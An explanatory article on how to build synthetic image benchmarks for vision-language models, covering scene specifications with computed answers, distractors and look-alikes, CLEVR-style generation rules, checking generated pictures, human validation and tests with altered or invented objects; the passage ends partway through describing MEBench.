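# Synthetic image benchmarks: how to build scenes with known answers and distractors, and how such tests fail

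## What a synthetic image benchmark is and what it claims to show

A synthetic image benchmark is a set of questions about pictures made for the test, rather than collected photographs. The builder plans what each picture will contain before making it, and so knows the right answer in advance. Researchers use these benchmarks to test fairly basic abilities one at a time, such as counting objects, naming their colours or saying which of two things is on the left. Most of the models tested are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Any chat assistant that can answer a question about a user's picture relies on a VLM.

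### A single test item

Each item in a benchmark has four parts: an image, a question, an expected answer and a scoring rule. In an invented example, the image shows a table with 3 real red apples, 2 wax apples of the same red, 4 red balls and 1 pear. The question is "How many real apples are there?" and the expected answer is 3. The scoring rule could be exact matching, which gives one point for "3" and nothing for any other reply. A model's score on the whole benchmark is then the share of items it gets right. Exact matching is the usual choice. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used it at least in part.

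A VLM handles such an item in stages. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting module converts those lists into a form that a language model can process alongside the words of the question, and the language model (the text decoder) writes the answer. *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) describes roughly this design, though the details vary from model to model. None of these stages is designed specifically for counting. Detail can also be lost as the image enters the model. *CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the encoder in two of the tested model families accepts only pictures of exactly 336 × 336 pixels, so the model has to shrink a larger picture or cut it up. If a faint seam is the only visible difference between the wax and the real apples, it may be lost before the image data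 reaches the language model.

The numbers of objects on the table are deliberate. Each plausible way of getting the question wrong ends on a different number.

| What the model counts | Objects included | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Real apples | 3 real apples | 3 |
| Anything that looks like an apple | 3 real apples, 2 wax apples | 5 |
| Red round things | 3 real apples, 2 wax apples, 4 balls | 9 |
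| Everything on the table | all objects | 10 |

So a wrong answer gives some evidence of how the model went wrong. A reply of 5 suggests that the model ignored the difference between fruit and wax, and 9 suggests that it went by colour and shape. Neither reply is proof, since a model could also reach 5 by miscounting the red round things. The right answer doesn't prove that the model counted correctly either. A model that misses one real apple and counts one wax apple also replies 3, as does one that guesses a popular small number. A single item is therefore weak evidence, and the builder needs many pictures in which the numbers vary.

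The wax apples, the balls and the pear are distractors, objects in the picture that are not the target but could pass for it or draw attention away from it. The wax apples are also look-alikes, which resemble members of a category without belonging to it in the ordinary sense. If the builder turns the question into multiple choice and offers 3, 5, 9 and 10, the wrong options are 5, 9 and 10. Many papers call wrong options distractors too, which is unfortunate because one item can easily contain both kinds and they test different things.

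### How the answer comes before the picture

The image is synthetic because it comes from a scene specification, a list of the objects with their attributes and positions. For the apple picture, this list would have ten entries, each giving a kind of object, a material, a colour and a place on the table. Rizzoli and colleagues call such a structure a "world" and generate both the picture and the questions from it. A program then computes the expected answer, 3, by counting the entries whose kind is "apple" and whose material is "real". This is ground truth by construction, since nobody has to look at the picture to obtain the answer. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), for instance, the scenes are arrangements of objects on a three-dimensional grid, and the same program renders the grid and computes the object counts from it.

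The pictures range from plain to lifelike. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025) begins with black circles on a white background. Arnould and colleagues render chessboards and poker tables in Blender, a 3D graphics program. *CompoSET* (2026) uses an image-generating AI model to produce pairs of pictures that should differ by exactly one edit. A renderer places objects where the specification puts them, but an image model works from a description and its output may not match, so generated pictures do not offer the same guarantee.

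Calling the computed answer "ground truth" also slightly overstates what it is. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is the product of human decisions, including in synthetic data, which people sometimes present as "perfect" or "known" truth. One of their examples is a widely used dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility into the poisonous class, and later users have treated both labels as fact. The apple picture depends on a similar decision. The program can count the entries labelled "real", but a person decided that a wax apple is not a real one, and would have to decide again about a dried or half-eaten apple. Constructing a scene protects against mistakes in recording its contents, but not against a poor choice of categories.

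### Why builders do not simply use photographs

Somebody has to look at a photograph and write down what is there, and people often get this wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation images of ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been the standard test of image recognition. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that a third of the images needed more than one label. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% were labelled wrongly and a further 13.8% were ambiguous. After the correction, some models dropped from near the top of the ranking to the bottom.

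Carelessness explains only some of the labeling problems; others come from ambiguous categories. One ambiguous case in POPE was a teddy bear under the label "bear", and the ImageNet annotators repeatedly faced questions such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun. The builder of the apple picture faces similar questions, but can settle them once, in advance, and word the item accordingly.

Questions about photographs also tend to have unevenly distributed answers. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions beginning "How many" in an early and popular set of questions about photographs. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in nine video benchmarks with counting questions. The median count in each was five or lower, and the three most common counts made up between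 45% and 93% of the videos. An average score on such data mostly measures how a model does on a few small numbers. Builders who make their own images can balance the answers, but they have to do it deliberately. One of the nine benchmarks, CLEVRER, is synthetic, and its three most common counts still cover 75.7% of the videos. Chapus and colleagues planned for balance in their own benchmark, which has exactly 100 videos for each of 26 counts.

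Synthetic scenes also let the builder control what else is in the picture. Sengupta and colleagues chose synthetic images because occlusion, texture, crowding and background clutter tend to occur together in real scenes, so a model that fails on a busy photograph could be failing because of any of them. In a synthetic scene, the builder can leave the three real apples in place, replace the wax apples with two more balls, and see whether the answer changes. This control is arguably the best reason to use synthetic images. Better annotators can correct bad labels, and careful selection of photographs can even out the answers, but neither can add a wax apple to a photograph that has none. A builder could photograph wax and real fruit on a table for a few dozen items, but this becomes impractical when every change of number, position or lighting needs a new arrangement and another shot.

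Finally, the model may have seen the photographs in training. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched the large image collections that developers use for training and found pictures from every benchmark they examined, with overlaps of up to 10%. They also cite an earlier check by the developers of CLIP, a model that many VLMs use as their vision encoder. The developers found substantial overlap in every dataset except synthetic ones, such as the rendered shapes of CLEVR, and those newer than the training data. Rizzoli and colleagues warn that CLEVR itself may now be in the training data of current VLMs, which is often secret. Test images protect against this problem only if they are new, and the builder of a synthetic benchmark can easily make new ones by running the program again.

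### From a score to a claim about a model

A benchmark that asks a model to count real apples among wax ones is meant to test a general ability, such as telling real things from imitations while counting. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark's score reflects the ability its builder says it measures. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity.

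In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) express the problem as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only in combination with assumptions A. They compare the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, where one failure can bring down the whole inference even if the other spans hold. A synthetic image benchmark involves four steps: the picture has to match the specification, the question has to fit the picture, the answer has to come from the ability being tested, and that ability has to carry over from made scenes to photographs.

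A scene's specification may list three real apples while the picture shows only two, because the third is hidden behind a ball. A careful builder can rule this out with a renderer, but it is harder with an image-generating model. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) tested how well such models produce specified scenes, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 97.65% on the simplest range of scenes but 65.72% on the most complex. If the picture is wrong and the expected answer still comes from the specification, a VLM that describes the picture correctly is marked wrong.

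*From picture to question.* If the question were only "How many apples are there?", a sensible person might count the wax apples too and answer 5, and the item would penalise their reading of the word "apple" rather than a failure of vision. Asking for "real" apples removes that ambiguity, but viewers must then be able to see the difference. If the wax apples are perfect imitations, the expected answer of 3 is correct according to the specification but cannot be determined from the picture.

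A shortcut is any route to the right answer that does not use the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term a little more narrowly, for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, and it appeared to succeed. However, the stars in the training pictures were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network had learned to tell them apart by position. An apple benchmark would have the same flaw if its program always put the real fruit at the front of the table. Some shortcuts work without the image, so builders run blind tests with the picture removed. Others rely on what a model remembers about the world. *CounterCount* (2026) compares ordinary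 pictures with altered ones in which the usual count is no longer right. The mean accuracy of 16 models falls from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of the errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. Results from the ordinary pictures alone could not have shown how much the models relied on memory.

Low scores need just as much care at this step. Arnould and colleagues observe that "How many dogs are in the image?" stops being a pure counting question once there are wolves in the picture. The apple item has the same problem, since the model must both count and recognise wax. Chapus and colleagues designed their videos to avoid this by including only one kind of plain cube or sphere in each, so poor recognition is unlikely to explain why no model got more than 27.6% of the counts exactly right.

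A model may do well on synthetic images and poorly on photographs, or the reverse. Comparisons so far suggest that models' rankings carry over from synthetic images to photographs better than their exact scores do.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) points out that, in AI evaluation generally, two well-supported steps form an argument only if the second begins where the first ended. Suppose volunteers see the apple pictures at full size and easily pick out the wax ones. The VLM then gets the pictures at 336 × 336 pixels and answers 5. Both results can be sound, but they concern different versions of the pictures. Before anyone concludes that the model cannot recognise imitations, someone has to check that people can still tell which apples are wax in the small versions.

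## Making a picture whose answer is known

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a procedure for making scenes and questions that many benchmark builders still use, and used it to make 100,000 pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Its rules for throwing out bad scenes and questions are still worth copying, although the models of 2016 are long obsolete.

### How CLEVR makes a scene

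The program first picks how many objects the scene will have, from three to ten. For each object, it randomly picks one of three shapes, two sizes, two materials (shiny "metal" or matte "rubber") and eight colours, giving 96 possible combinations. The scene specification lists each object's attributes and position on the ground, and records which objects are left of, right of, in front of or behind which others.

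The rendering program adds objects to the scene one at a time, following rules described in its guide, *CLEVR Image Generation*. It picks a random position for each object and accepts it only if the object's centre is at least a minimum distance from every other centre. It also requires a margin between each pair of objects from left to right and from front to back, so that no object is only barely to the left of another. If it can't place an object after a fixed number of attempts, it deletes all the objects and starts again. Johnson and colleagues instead describe the margins as gaps between the objects' centres in the finished picture. That version is probably the better one to copy, because two objects with a clear gap on the ground can end up close together in the picture if the camera is low.

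Objects that don't collide can still hide one another from the camera. To catch this, the program makes a rough version of the picture with no lighting or shading and each object in its own flat colour, then counts the pixels of each colour. Every object must show at least 100 pixels in a 320 × 240 picture. This rule is lenient, since 100 pixels is about 0.13% of the picture and a large cube can pass with only a corner showing. Blender then renders the scene properly, which took about four seconds per picture on a good graphics card of the time. At that speed, one card would take a little under five days to render the whole collection.

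Each question has both an English sentence and a small program that runs on the specification. "How many red things are there?" corresponds to `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`, which takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. The apple question from the previous section would be `count(filter_material(real, filter_kind(apple, scene())))`. Johnson and colleagues wrote 90 such program templates, with an average of four English phrasings each, and the computer fills in the colours, shapes and relations.

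Filling in templates at random produces a lot of bad questions. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is ill-posed if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, because "the cube" could mean any of them. The same question is degenerate if the scene has only one cube, because the sphere isn't needed to identify it. The program rejects both kinds. To detect ill-posed questions, it uses a function that returns the one object matching a description and raises an error if none or several match. Most random combinations fail, so the program fills in each template step by step and drops a combination as soon as it doesn't fit the scene. For example, it skips questions about spheres if the scene has none.

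Ambiguity is harder to remove when it lies in the words. Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to match the way people use spatial terms, so they settled for a geometric definition. One object is "behind" another if it is further along the camera's line of sight, measured on the ground. A program can apply this definition easily, but under it a cube at the far left of the picture can be "behind" a sphere at the far right, which few people would say.

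Making the scene before the question also prevents contradictions. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* gives the example of requiring that A contains B, B contains C, and C contains A. Each requirement is possible alone, but no picture can satisfy all three. A builder who starts from a list of requirements has to watch for such cases, but they cannot arise if the builder starts from a scene and writes down only what is true of it.

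### Five ways to make the picture

CLEVR used 3D rendering, but the same kind of specification can lead to a picture by other routes.

| Route | Control | Realism | Cost of one more picture | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing flat shapes | Complete | Very low | Almost nothing | Differences too faint to see |
| Rendering in 3D | Complete, including light and camera | Depends on the 3D models | Seconds of computing, once the models exist | Hidden or tiny objects |
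| Pasting or editing objects into pictures | Good for the added object, poor for the rest | Mixed | Low | Wrong light, scale or outline |
| Generating from text | A request, with no guarantee | High | Seconds, multiplied by the number of rejects | Missing, extra or wrong objects |
| Photographing staged objects | Good, but by hand | Complete | Minutes of someone's time | Mistakes in setting out the objects |

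Drawn shapes let a builder test every combination of properties instead of a sample. In CIVET, Rizzoli and colleagues combined four shapes, six colours and three kinds of surface sheen, and placed each combination in every cell of a 9 × 9 grid. This makes 5,832 pictures with one object each, so they can report a model's accuracy for each cell. They preferred flat drawings to CLEVR's scenes partly because shadows, reflections and overlaps could affect the results. But the drawings look nothing like photographs. Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), in *Auto-Comp*, object that VLMs learned from quite different images, so results on such drawings may not carry over to other images.

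Rendering in 3D is more complicated, but it gives control over light, viewpoint and overlap. In BYO-Eval, by Arnould and colleagues, the builder writes a configuration file that lists the settings to vary and their possible values. The program then renders every combination several times. For example, four object counts and five levels of blur, with ten pictures of each combination, make 200 pictures. Everything else stays constant, so if accuracy falls as blur increases, blur is the obvious explanation.

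The material is often the hard part of rendering. A renderer represents wax as a set of numbers for colour, gloss and how light passes through the surface, and someone has to choose those numbers. If the rendered apples look more like plastic, the benchmark tests whether models recognise plastic apples, even though the specification labels them wax. Photographing real wax apples avoids this problem, but at five minutes per arrangement, 1,000 pictures take more than 80 hours.

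Pasting objects cut from photographs into a picture keeps the objects real and their positions under control, but the editing can leave traces that reveal it. Rizzoli and colleagues cut a zebra, a giraffe and an elephant out of photographs and put each into all 81 cells of their grid.

Text-to-image models offer the most realism for the least work. Sbrolli and colleagues turn a short specification, such as two objects with a colour each, into two descriptions. One is plain and asks for a white background, while the other places the same objects in a realistic setting such as a photography studio. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then draws both. *VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) starts with only the name of a task. A language model writes a question, its answer and a detailed image description that contains the answer, and a Google image model draws the picture. The paper uses the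 results to train VLMs, but the same pipeline could produce a benchmark.

For the apple benchmark, rendering is probably the best main method, with a few dozen staged photographs to check that the rendered wax looks like real wax.

### When the picture does not show what the specification lists

Even a perfect renderer can produce a picture that doesn't show everything in the specification.

Overlap is the simplest case. Arnould and colleagues partly overlapped playing cards and found that two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-4-Scout, counted too few. A miscount is the model's mistake as long as a recognisable strip of each card is visible. But if one card completely covers another, the builder is at fault, because the specification still counts the hidden card. Blur raises the same problem. Both models counted too many objects as the blur increased, but beyond some level of blur a person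 could not count them either.

Objects can also become too small when a model resizes the picture. If a model shrinks a 1344 × 1344 picture to fit the 336 × 336 encoder mentioned earlier, each side becomes four times shorter and each area sixteen times smaller. An object that shows 100 pixels in the original, enough to pass CLEVR's test, is left with about six. Other models cut a large picture into pieces or accept it at full size, so the same picture may be usable for some models but not others. Rizzoli and colleagues ran preliminary experiments on image size and chose 672 × 672 for their drawn shapes and 1344 × 1344 for the pasted animals. A builder who doesn't know which models people will test should apply the visibility rules to the smallest version that any model is likely to receive.

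Borderline cases need a margin. VVRBench, the benchmark from *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, uses pictures 512 pixels wide. In its worked example, the program describes one group of shapes as left of another only if at least 16 pixels separate them, although its checking program would accept 12. The extra four pixels keep the reference pictures away from the threshold. Its developers also collected 3,947 human judgements to set boundaries such as where one colour name gives way to another and how close two shapes must be to count as touching. They found no stable boundary for absolute size, so VVRBench limits size questions to whether one thing is larger or smaller than another. An apple benchmark should likewise avoid questions about "the large apple".

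A difference may also be present in every pixel but too faint to see reliably. In CIVET, the best of five models scored 64% on questions about an object's gloss, where guessing gives 50%. Model scores alone can't show whether the models are bad at seeing gloss or the gloss is hard to see in the drawings. This matters for wax fruit, since gloss is one of the few things that distinguish it from real fruit.

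### How often image generators miss a specification

Text-to-image models may also leave out an object they were told to draw, and VVRBench measures how often they depart from a specification. Its prompts specify arrangements of coloured circles, squares and triangles, and a program checks each picture by separating the colours, finding connected regions and classifying their shapes. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement, including a plain background and no extra objects.

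GPT-Image-2 dropped to about 66% on the most complex of these tasks, but the other results were much lower. On a harder set of 720 tasks, it solved 10.28%, and its successor, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, solved 21.39%. Models with downloadable weights, which many researchers use because they are cheap to run in bulk, did far worse than GPT-Image-2 on the main set of 10,000 tasks. The best of them, FLUX.2-dev, solved 19.15%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which generated Auto-Comp's pictures, solved 2.45%.

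VVRBench's measure of complexity gives a rough idea of where the apple scene would fall. Specifying the colour, shape and number of a group of *n* objects adds 3 × (1 + log₂ *n*). For groups of 3, 2, 4 and 1, the total is:

3 × (2.58 + 2 + 3 + 1) ≈ 25.8

That puts a comparable scene of flat shapes in the middle of the five complexity ranges, where GPT-Image-2 solves 91.00% of the tasks, FLUX.2-dev 12.42% and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 0.20%. So even with GPT-Image-2, about one picture in eleven would be wrong, not counting any failure to draw a wax apple that people can tell from a real one. An error rate that high could easily hide the difference between two good VLMs.

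The errors are also a problem for a counting benchmark because they can change the number of objects in the picture. On the harder set, GPT-Image-2 met 99% of the colour requirements but only 75% of those for exact numbers, and 49% of its pictures contained unrequested objects. In one example from the main set, a model asked for an orange circle on a plain pink background added vases, a bowl and an apple.

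Some of these failures are errors by the checking program. Before its final adjustment, it agreed with people on 89.4% of 508 clear cases. The released version agrees on 94.7%, but the developers used those cases to adjust it, so that figure is probably a little high. The gap between the best and worst image models is much too large for such errors to explain.

### Checking generated pictures

Builders who use image models therefore generate many more pictures than they need and discard most of them. Auto-Comp's filter has three stages. A detection model looks for the named objects and checks their number. For the plain pictures, a program then masks the objects and confirms that the rest is white. Finally, a VLM, Gemma 3 12B, answers questions such as "What color is the monitor?", and the filter keeps the picture only if every answer matches the specification. Sbrolli and colleagues started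 with 100,000 descriptions of each kind and report the share that remained after each stage.

| Requested picture | After the object check | After the background check | After the final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coloured objects, white background | 74.1% | 67.6% | 26.4% |
| Two coloured objects, realistic scene | 79.5% | – | 36.2% |
| Three objects in given positions, white background | 49.2% | 31.6% | 7.5% |
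| Three objects in given positions, realistic scene | 43.3% | – | 5.2% |

For three coloured objects, only about 3% survived in either setting, or one picture in 33. The apple scene has ten objects.

Zhou and colleagues use a stronger image model and a single check. They turn each question and answer into a statement, such as "The red cube is to the left of the blue sphere", and ask Gemini 3 Pro whether the picture matches it. If it doesn't, the system can request a small edit or try again. To test the check, they inspected all 140 pictures from one production run, including the rejected ones. The image model had drawn 109 correctly and 31 wrongly. Gemini accepted 99 of the correct pictures and one of the wrong ones, a sailboat pointing right when it should have pointed left. It rejected the other ten correct pictures, including one of a forklift that faced the camera as requested.

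One bad picture in 100 accepted ones is a good result, though with a sample that small the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The result also comes from questions about fairly conspicuous facts. Zhou and colleagues tell the judge to ignore minor details, which is sensible when the question is which way a boat is pointing. But a seam on a wax apple is also a minor detail, so a judge with those instructions might well accept a picture with five identical apples.

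As the ten rejected pictures suggest, a checking model tends to remove correct pictures that are hard for it, because it can only confirm what it can see. Suppose an image model draws 100 correct apple scenes, 60 with an obvious seam on the wax apples and 40 with a faint one. The checker recognises all the obvious seams and half of the faint ones, so it keeps 80 pictures. A tested VLM that recognises exactly the same seams would score 80% on the full set but 100% on the filtered one. Inspecting the accepted pictures would not reveal this, because they are all correct, so somebody has to look at the rejected ones, as Zhou and colleagues did.

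Auto-Comp is exposed to this risk, since Sbrolli and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 12B on pictures that it had helped to select. The results show no obvious benefit to Gemma. On pictures of two objects against a white background, it chose correctly between two captions with the colours swapped 88.3% of the time, compared with 90.3% for InternVL3-14B, which had no part in the selection. But nobody knows how either model would have done on correct pictures that Gemma rejected. Sbrolli and colleagues found that their automatic checks agreed with people in 94–98% of cases, depending on the type of picture, but these figures don't separate bad pictures that were accepted from good ones that were rejected.

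A model can influence the selection even when no image generator is involved. To choose animals to paste into their scenes, Rizzoli and colleagues had CLIP classify objects in photographs, kept the three categories it classified best, and picked by hand from the ten highest-scoring examples of each. CLIP is also the vision encoder in three of the four VLMs they tested. This was a reasonable way to find clear, recognisable animals, and CLIP identified the animal in only 67% of the finished pictures, so the pictures were not trivially easy. Still, the results give little evidence of how the models would do with animals that CLIP tends to misclassify.

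Filtering can also undo the balance the builder planned. Auto-Comp ended up with fewer magenta and olive objects than red or blue ones, and with many more objects "over" others than "under" them, because the image model was bad at the rare cases. A counting benchmark would probably lose pictures with larger counts in the same way. The builder can compensate by generating until each count has enough pictures, but the surviving pictures of nine apples may then be unusually tidy. Keeping the failed pictures and correcting their labels would require somebody to count the apples in each one, which brings back the annotation errors that synthetic images were supposed to avoid.

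### Having people answer from the picture alone

The most direct way to test whether a picture contains its answer is to show people the picture and the question, without the specification, and check whether they give the expected answer. Johnson and colleagues did this with 5,500 randomly chosen CLEVR questions, taking the majority answer of three online workers for each.

Asking people to choose the correct caption for a picture is a stricter test than asking them whether the picture matches its description. Someone who has read "three real apples and two wax ones" will look for two wax apples and may persuade themselves they see them. Sbrolli and colleagues ran both kinds of study, with separate teams of four graduate-level evaluators. When people chose from the same sort of options as the models, though never from more than 50, they were right between 93.5% and 97.5% of the time. Nearly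 all of the pictures could therefore be answered, so unclear pictures can't explain the models' much lower scores on three-object captions with repeated colours or objects.

If people score 95%, one item in twenty still needs explaining. Some of those items will be fine, because people get bored and miscount. But if three people independently give the same unexpected answer, the picture or the question is probably at fault, so it is useful to record the answers themselves and not only whether they were right. As with the shrunken apple pictures earlier, people should also see the picture at the size the model receives.

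### The apple scene from start to finish

A complete set of rules might look like this example, which uses invented numbers. The builder renders pictures at 1344 × 1344 pixels and expects some models to shrink them to 336 × 336.

| Rule | In the rendered picture | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Width of an apple | about 240 pixels | about 60 pixels |
| Visible part of each object | at least 70% | at least 70% |
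| Width of the seam on a wax apple | at least 8 pixels | at least 2 pixels |
| Visible area of the seam | at least 960 pixels | at least 60 pixels |
| Horizontal gap for "left of" | at least 48 pixels | at least 12 pixels |

The program begins with the list of ten objects: three real apples, two wax apples, four balls and a pear. It places them one by one on a tabletop 45 cm square, with the centres at least 10 cm apart, since each object is about 8 cm wide. After 50 failed attempts to place an object, it clears the table and starts again.

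The program next renders a rough version in flat colours. CLEVR's 100-pixel rule is too weak here, because a viewer must see enough of each apple to judge what it is made of. Instead, the program renders each object once alone and once with the others in place, and compares the two visible areas. Suppose a ball in front of the third real apple leaves 25,000 of its 45,000 pixels visible. This is 56%, below the 70% limit, so the program moves the ball and tries again. The seams have their own flat colour, so if a wax apple's seam faces away from the camera, the program finds no pixels of that colour and rotates the apple.

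Another check is based on VVRBench, which changes a single requirement and confirms that its checking program then rejects the unchanged picture. Here the program replaces one real apple with a wax one in the specification, which lowers the expected answer from 3 to 2, and renders the scene again. It then shrinks both pictures and compares them. If fewer than 60 pixels differ noticeably, the picture has hardly changed even though the answer has, and the builder needs to make wax apples look more different from real ones.

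The program only then renders the final picture and runs the question on the specification, which gives 3. It can add other questions about the same scene. It rejects "What colour is the apple behind the ball?" because there are four balls. It accepts "Is the pear to the left of all the real apples?" if the pear's centre is at least 48 pixels horizontally from the centre of each real apple. This gap is a slightly larger share of the picture's width than VVRBench's 16 pixels in 512.

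Finally, three people each answer the counting question for 200 of the pictures, at the small size. The builder might require the majority answer to match the computed one in at least 95% of them. If it doesn't, it is better to find out what the failures have in common, perhaps a seam in shadow, add a rule against it and render the whole set again. Deleting only the failures would leave the same fault in the pictures that nobody checked. If many of the answers are 5, people may have missed the seams or may count wax apples as apples. Asking them to point to the wax ones would show which.

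## Choosing the objects: everyday, unfamiliar, toy and imitation

A five-legged dog or a shape with no name is as easy to render as an apple. The choice matters because each kind of object rules out one explanation for a model's answer and usually allows another. Everyday objects are easy to ask about, but a model may answer from memory rather than by looking at the image. Invented shapes prevent this, but they have no names to use in questions or answers. For toys and imitations, people disagree about the right answer.

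### Everyday objects and what a model remembers

Everyday objects save the builder a lot of work because both volunteers and the models that check generated pictures can name them without special training. But a model being tested can recognise a dog and answer that it has four legs without counting them. One remedy, used in CounterCount, is to alter the object so that the correct count differs from the usual one.

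Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made a wide range of such alterations. For the animal pictures, one AI model listed 100 well-known species, and an image model drew each from the side and then added a leg. The team discarded unclear pictures and kept 91 animals (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals). They also changed the number of stripes on shoe logos, stars on flags, rows on game boards and pieces on chessboards. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17.05% across the seven kinds of test picture and 2.12% on animal legs, and about three quarters of all their answers matched common knowledge instead of the picture.

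These scores are no guide to current models, but the follow-up checks are still useful. A model might answer "four" only because the fifth leg was hard to see, so Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders. It got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time, so the information survived the encoder and the models lost it or failed to use it later. Still, people working under time pressure scored from about 45% to 96% on the benchmark, which suggests that some of the pictures were not easy. Removing the background raised the models' average to 38.14%, apparently because the surroundings had biased them toward the familiar answer.

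One of the tests contained no familiar objects. It showed a grid in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell, and the models had to count the marks in that cell. They got 22.44% right, and over half of their errors matched the pattern. Replacing dogs with abstract shapes is therefore not enough if the shapes form a pattern that suggests an answer.

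Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested whether models fail on altered objects because they can't detect the change or because what they learned in training overrides it. They used the same image model for the ordinary and altered pictures so that style would not give the altered ones away. Two people labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the team kept a picture only if both gave that answer. They then put up to 32 solved examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer 5. Each answer appeared equally often, as far as possible, so that repeating the most common one would not improve a model's score.

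With 16 examples, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, rose by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. Vo and colleagues had found that examples did not help. Wang and colleagues attribute that earlier result to too few examples with too little variety in their answers. This is plausible, although the two studies also tested different models.

If a few examples are enough to correct the answer, the model could presumably already count legs. The examples may instead help by revealing that the test contains strange animals, just as a person who has seen a five-legged dog will look more carefully at the next one. With examples, the same model gained 29.4 points when counting legs on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones, as might happen if the examples biased its answers toward unusual numbers. On either explanation, failing without examples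 does not show that a model cannot count legs.

The examples helped less with animals that had four or five visible legs than with those that had fewer. They also did not reliably help with counting 8 to 16 plain shapes, where there is nothing to remember. This suggests an easy check for any counting benchmark, which is to ask the same question about ordinary objects, altered objects and plain shapes. A model that fails only on the altered objects probably relies on memory, while one that also fails on the plain shapes has trouble counting.

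Altered objects can be hard to make because image generators, like the models being tested, tend to default to the familiar version. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four. Flags and game boards were easier because a program could draw them exactly.

The apple scene is invented, so a model can't have memorized how many apples are on the table. But it has probably learned that red, round things with stalks are fruit, and that is enough to make it answer 5 instead of the correct 3.

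### Invented shapes and the missing word

Invented shapes seem to prevent VLMs from answering from memory, but they also lack names, which VLMs appear to depend on even when the question doesn't need them.

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a matching task. One picture contains a marked shape, and the model has to find the same shape among four in a second picture, so guessing gives 25%. Some trials took shapes from a set of ten common ones, such as stars and circles, and others used "squiggles", smooth curves that a program drew through random points. Qwen3-VL 8B matched 99.7% of the common shapes but only 57.1% of the squiggles. When the prompt told it to think step by step, its score on squiggles fell to 37.7%, because it described them vaguely or wrongly and then relied on the descriptions.

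The squiggles are probably also harder to tell apart, since two random curves can look more alike than a star and a circle. To allow for this, the team compared the model's internal representations of the shapes instead of using its written answers. This method matched all of the common shapes and 86.1% of the squiggles. So the squiggles were somewhat harder to tell apart, but this explains only part of the gap.

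The team then taught a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 2B, an arbitrary name for each squiggle and repeated the matching task. Its accuracy rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings of characters as names, 70.2% with human names and 86.0% with the names of ordinary objects. The training also gave the model practice in telling these particular squiggles apart, so the names may not explain the whole gain. But the model did use the names in its written reasoning. It would note that the marked shape and one of the options were both a "brick" and choose that option. However, training the same model directly on the matching task, without names, raised its accuracy to 98.7% on new squiggles and also worked for simple mazes, which look nothing like squiggles.

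A low score on invented shapes can mean that the model cannot detect the differences between them, or that it detects the differences but has no words for keeping track of them. To find out which, a benchmark builder can teach the model names for the shapes in the prompt and check whether the score improves.

### MEBench: invented objects among familiar ones

A question about an invented object has to give it a name. *MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) tests how models interpret such names, using an idea from research on how children learn words. A child who sees a toy duck and an unfamiliar gadget, and hears "Look at the blicket", will usually look at the gadget, because the duck already has a name. Psychologists call the assumption that each object has only one name "mutual exclusivity".

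The familiar objects come from Toys4K, a collection of 4,179 toy-like 3D models in 105 everyday categories, such as cars and dogs. Another 64 objects are abstract and come mostly from an existing set of geometric 3D models. They are unlikely to have a settled name, though they are not strictly new. For each scene, a program selects objects at random and gives the abstract ones random colours and materials. It uses a physics simulation to find natural resting poses and places the objects in a furnished living room or bedroom without collisions. It then renders the scene from 25 viewpoints, and the test uses only views in which every object is visible. Each setting has 100 scenes, which makes 2,500 pictures.

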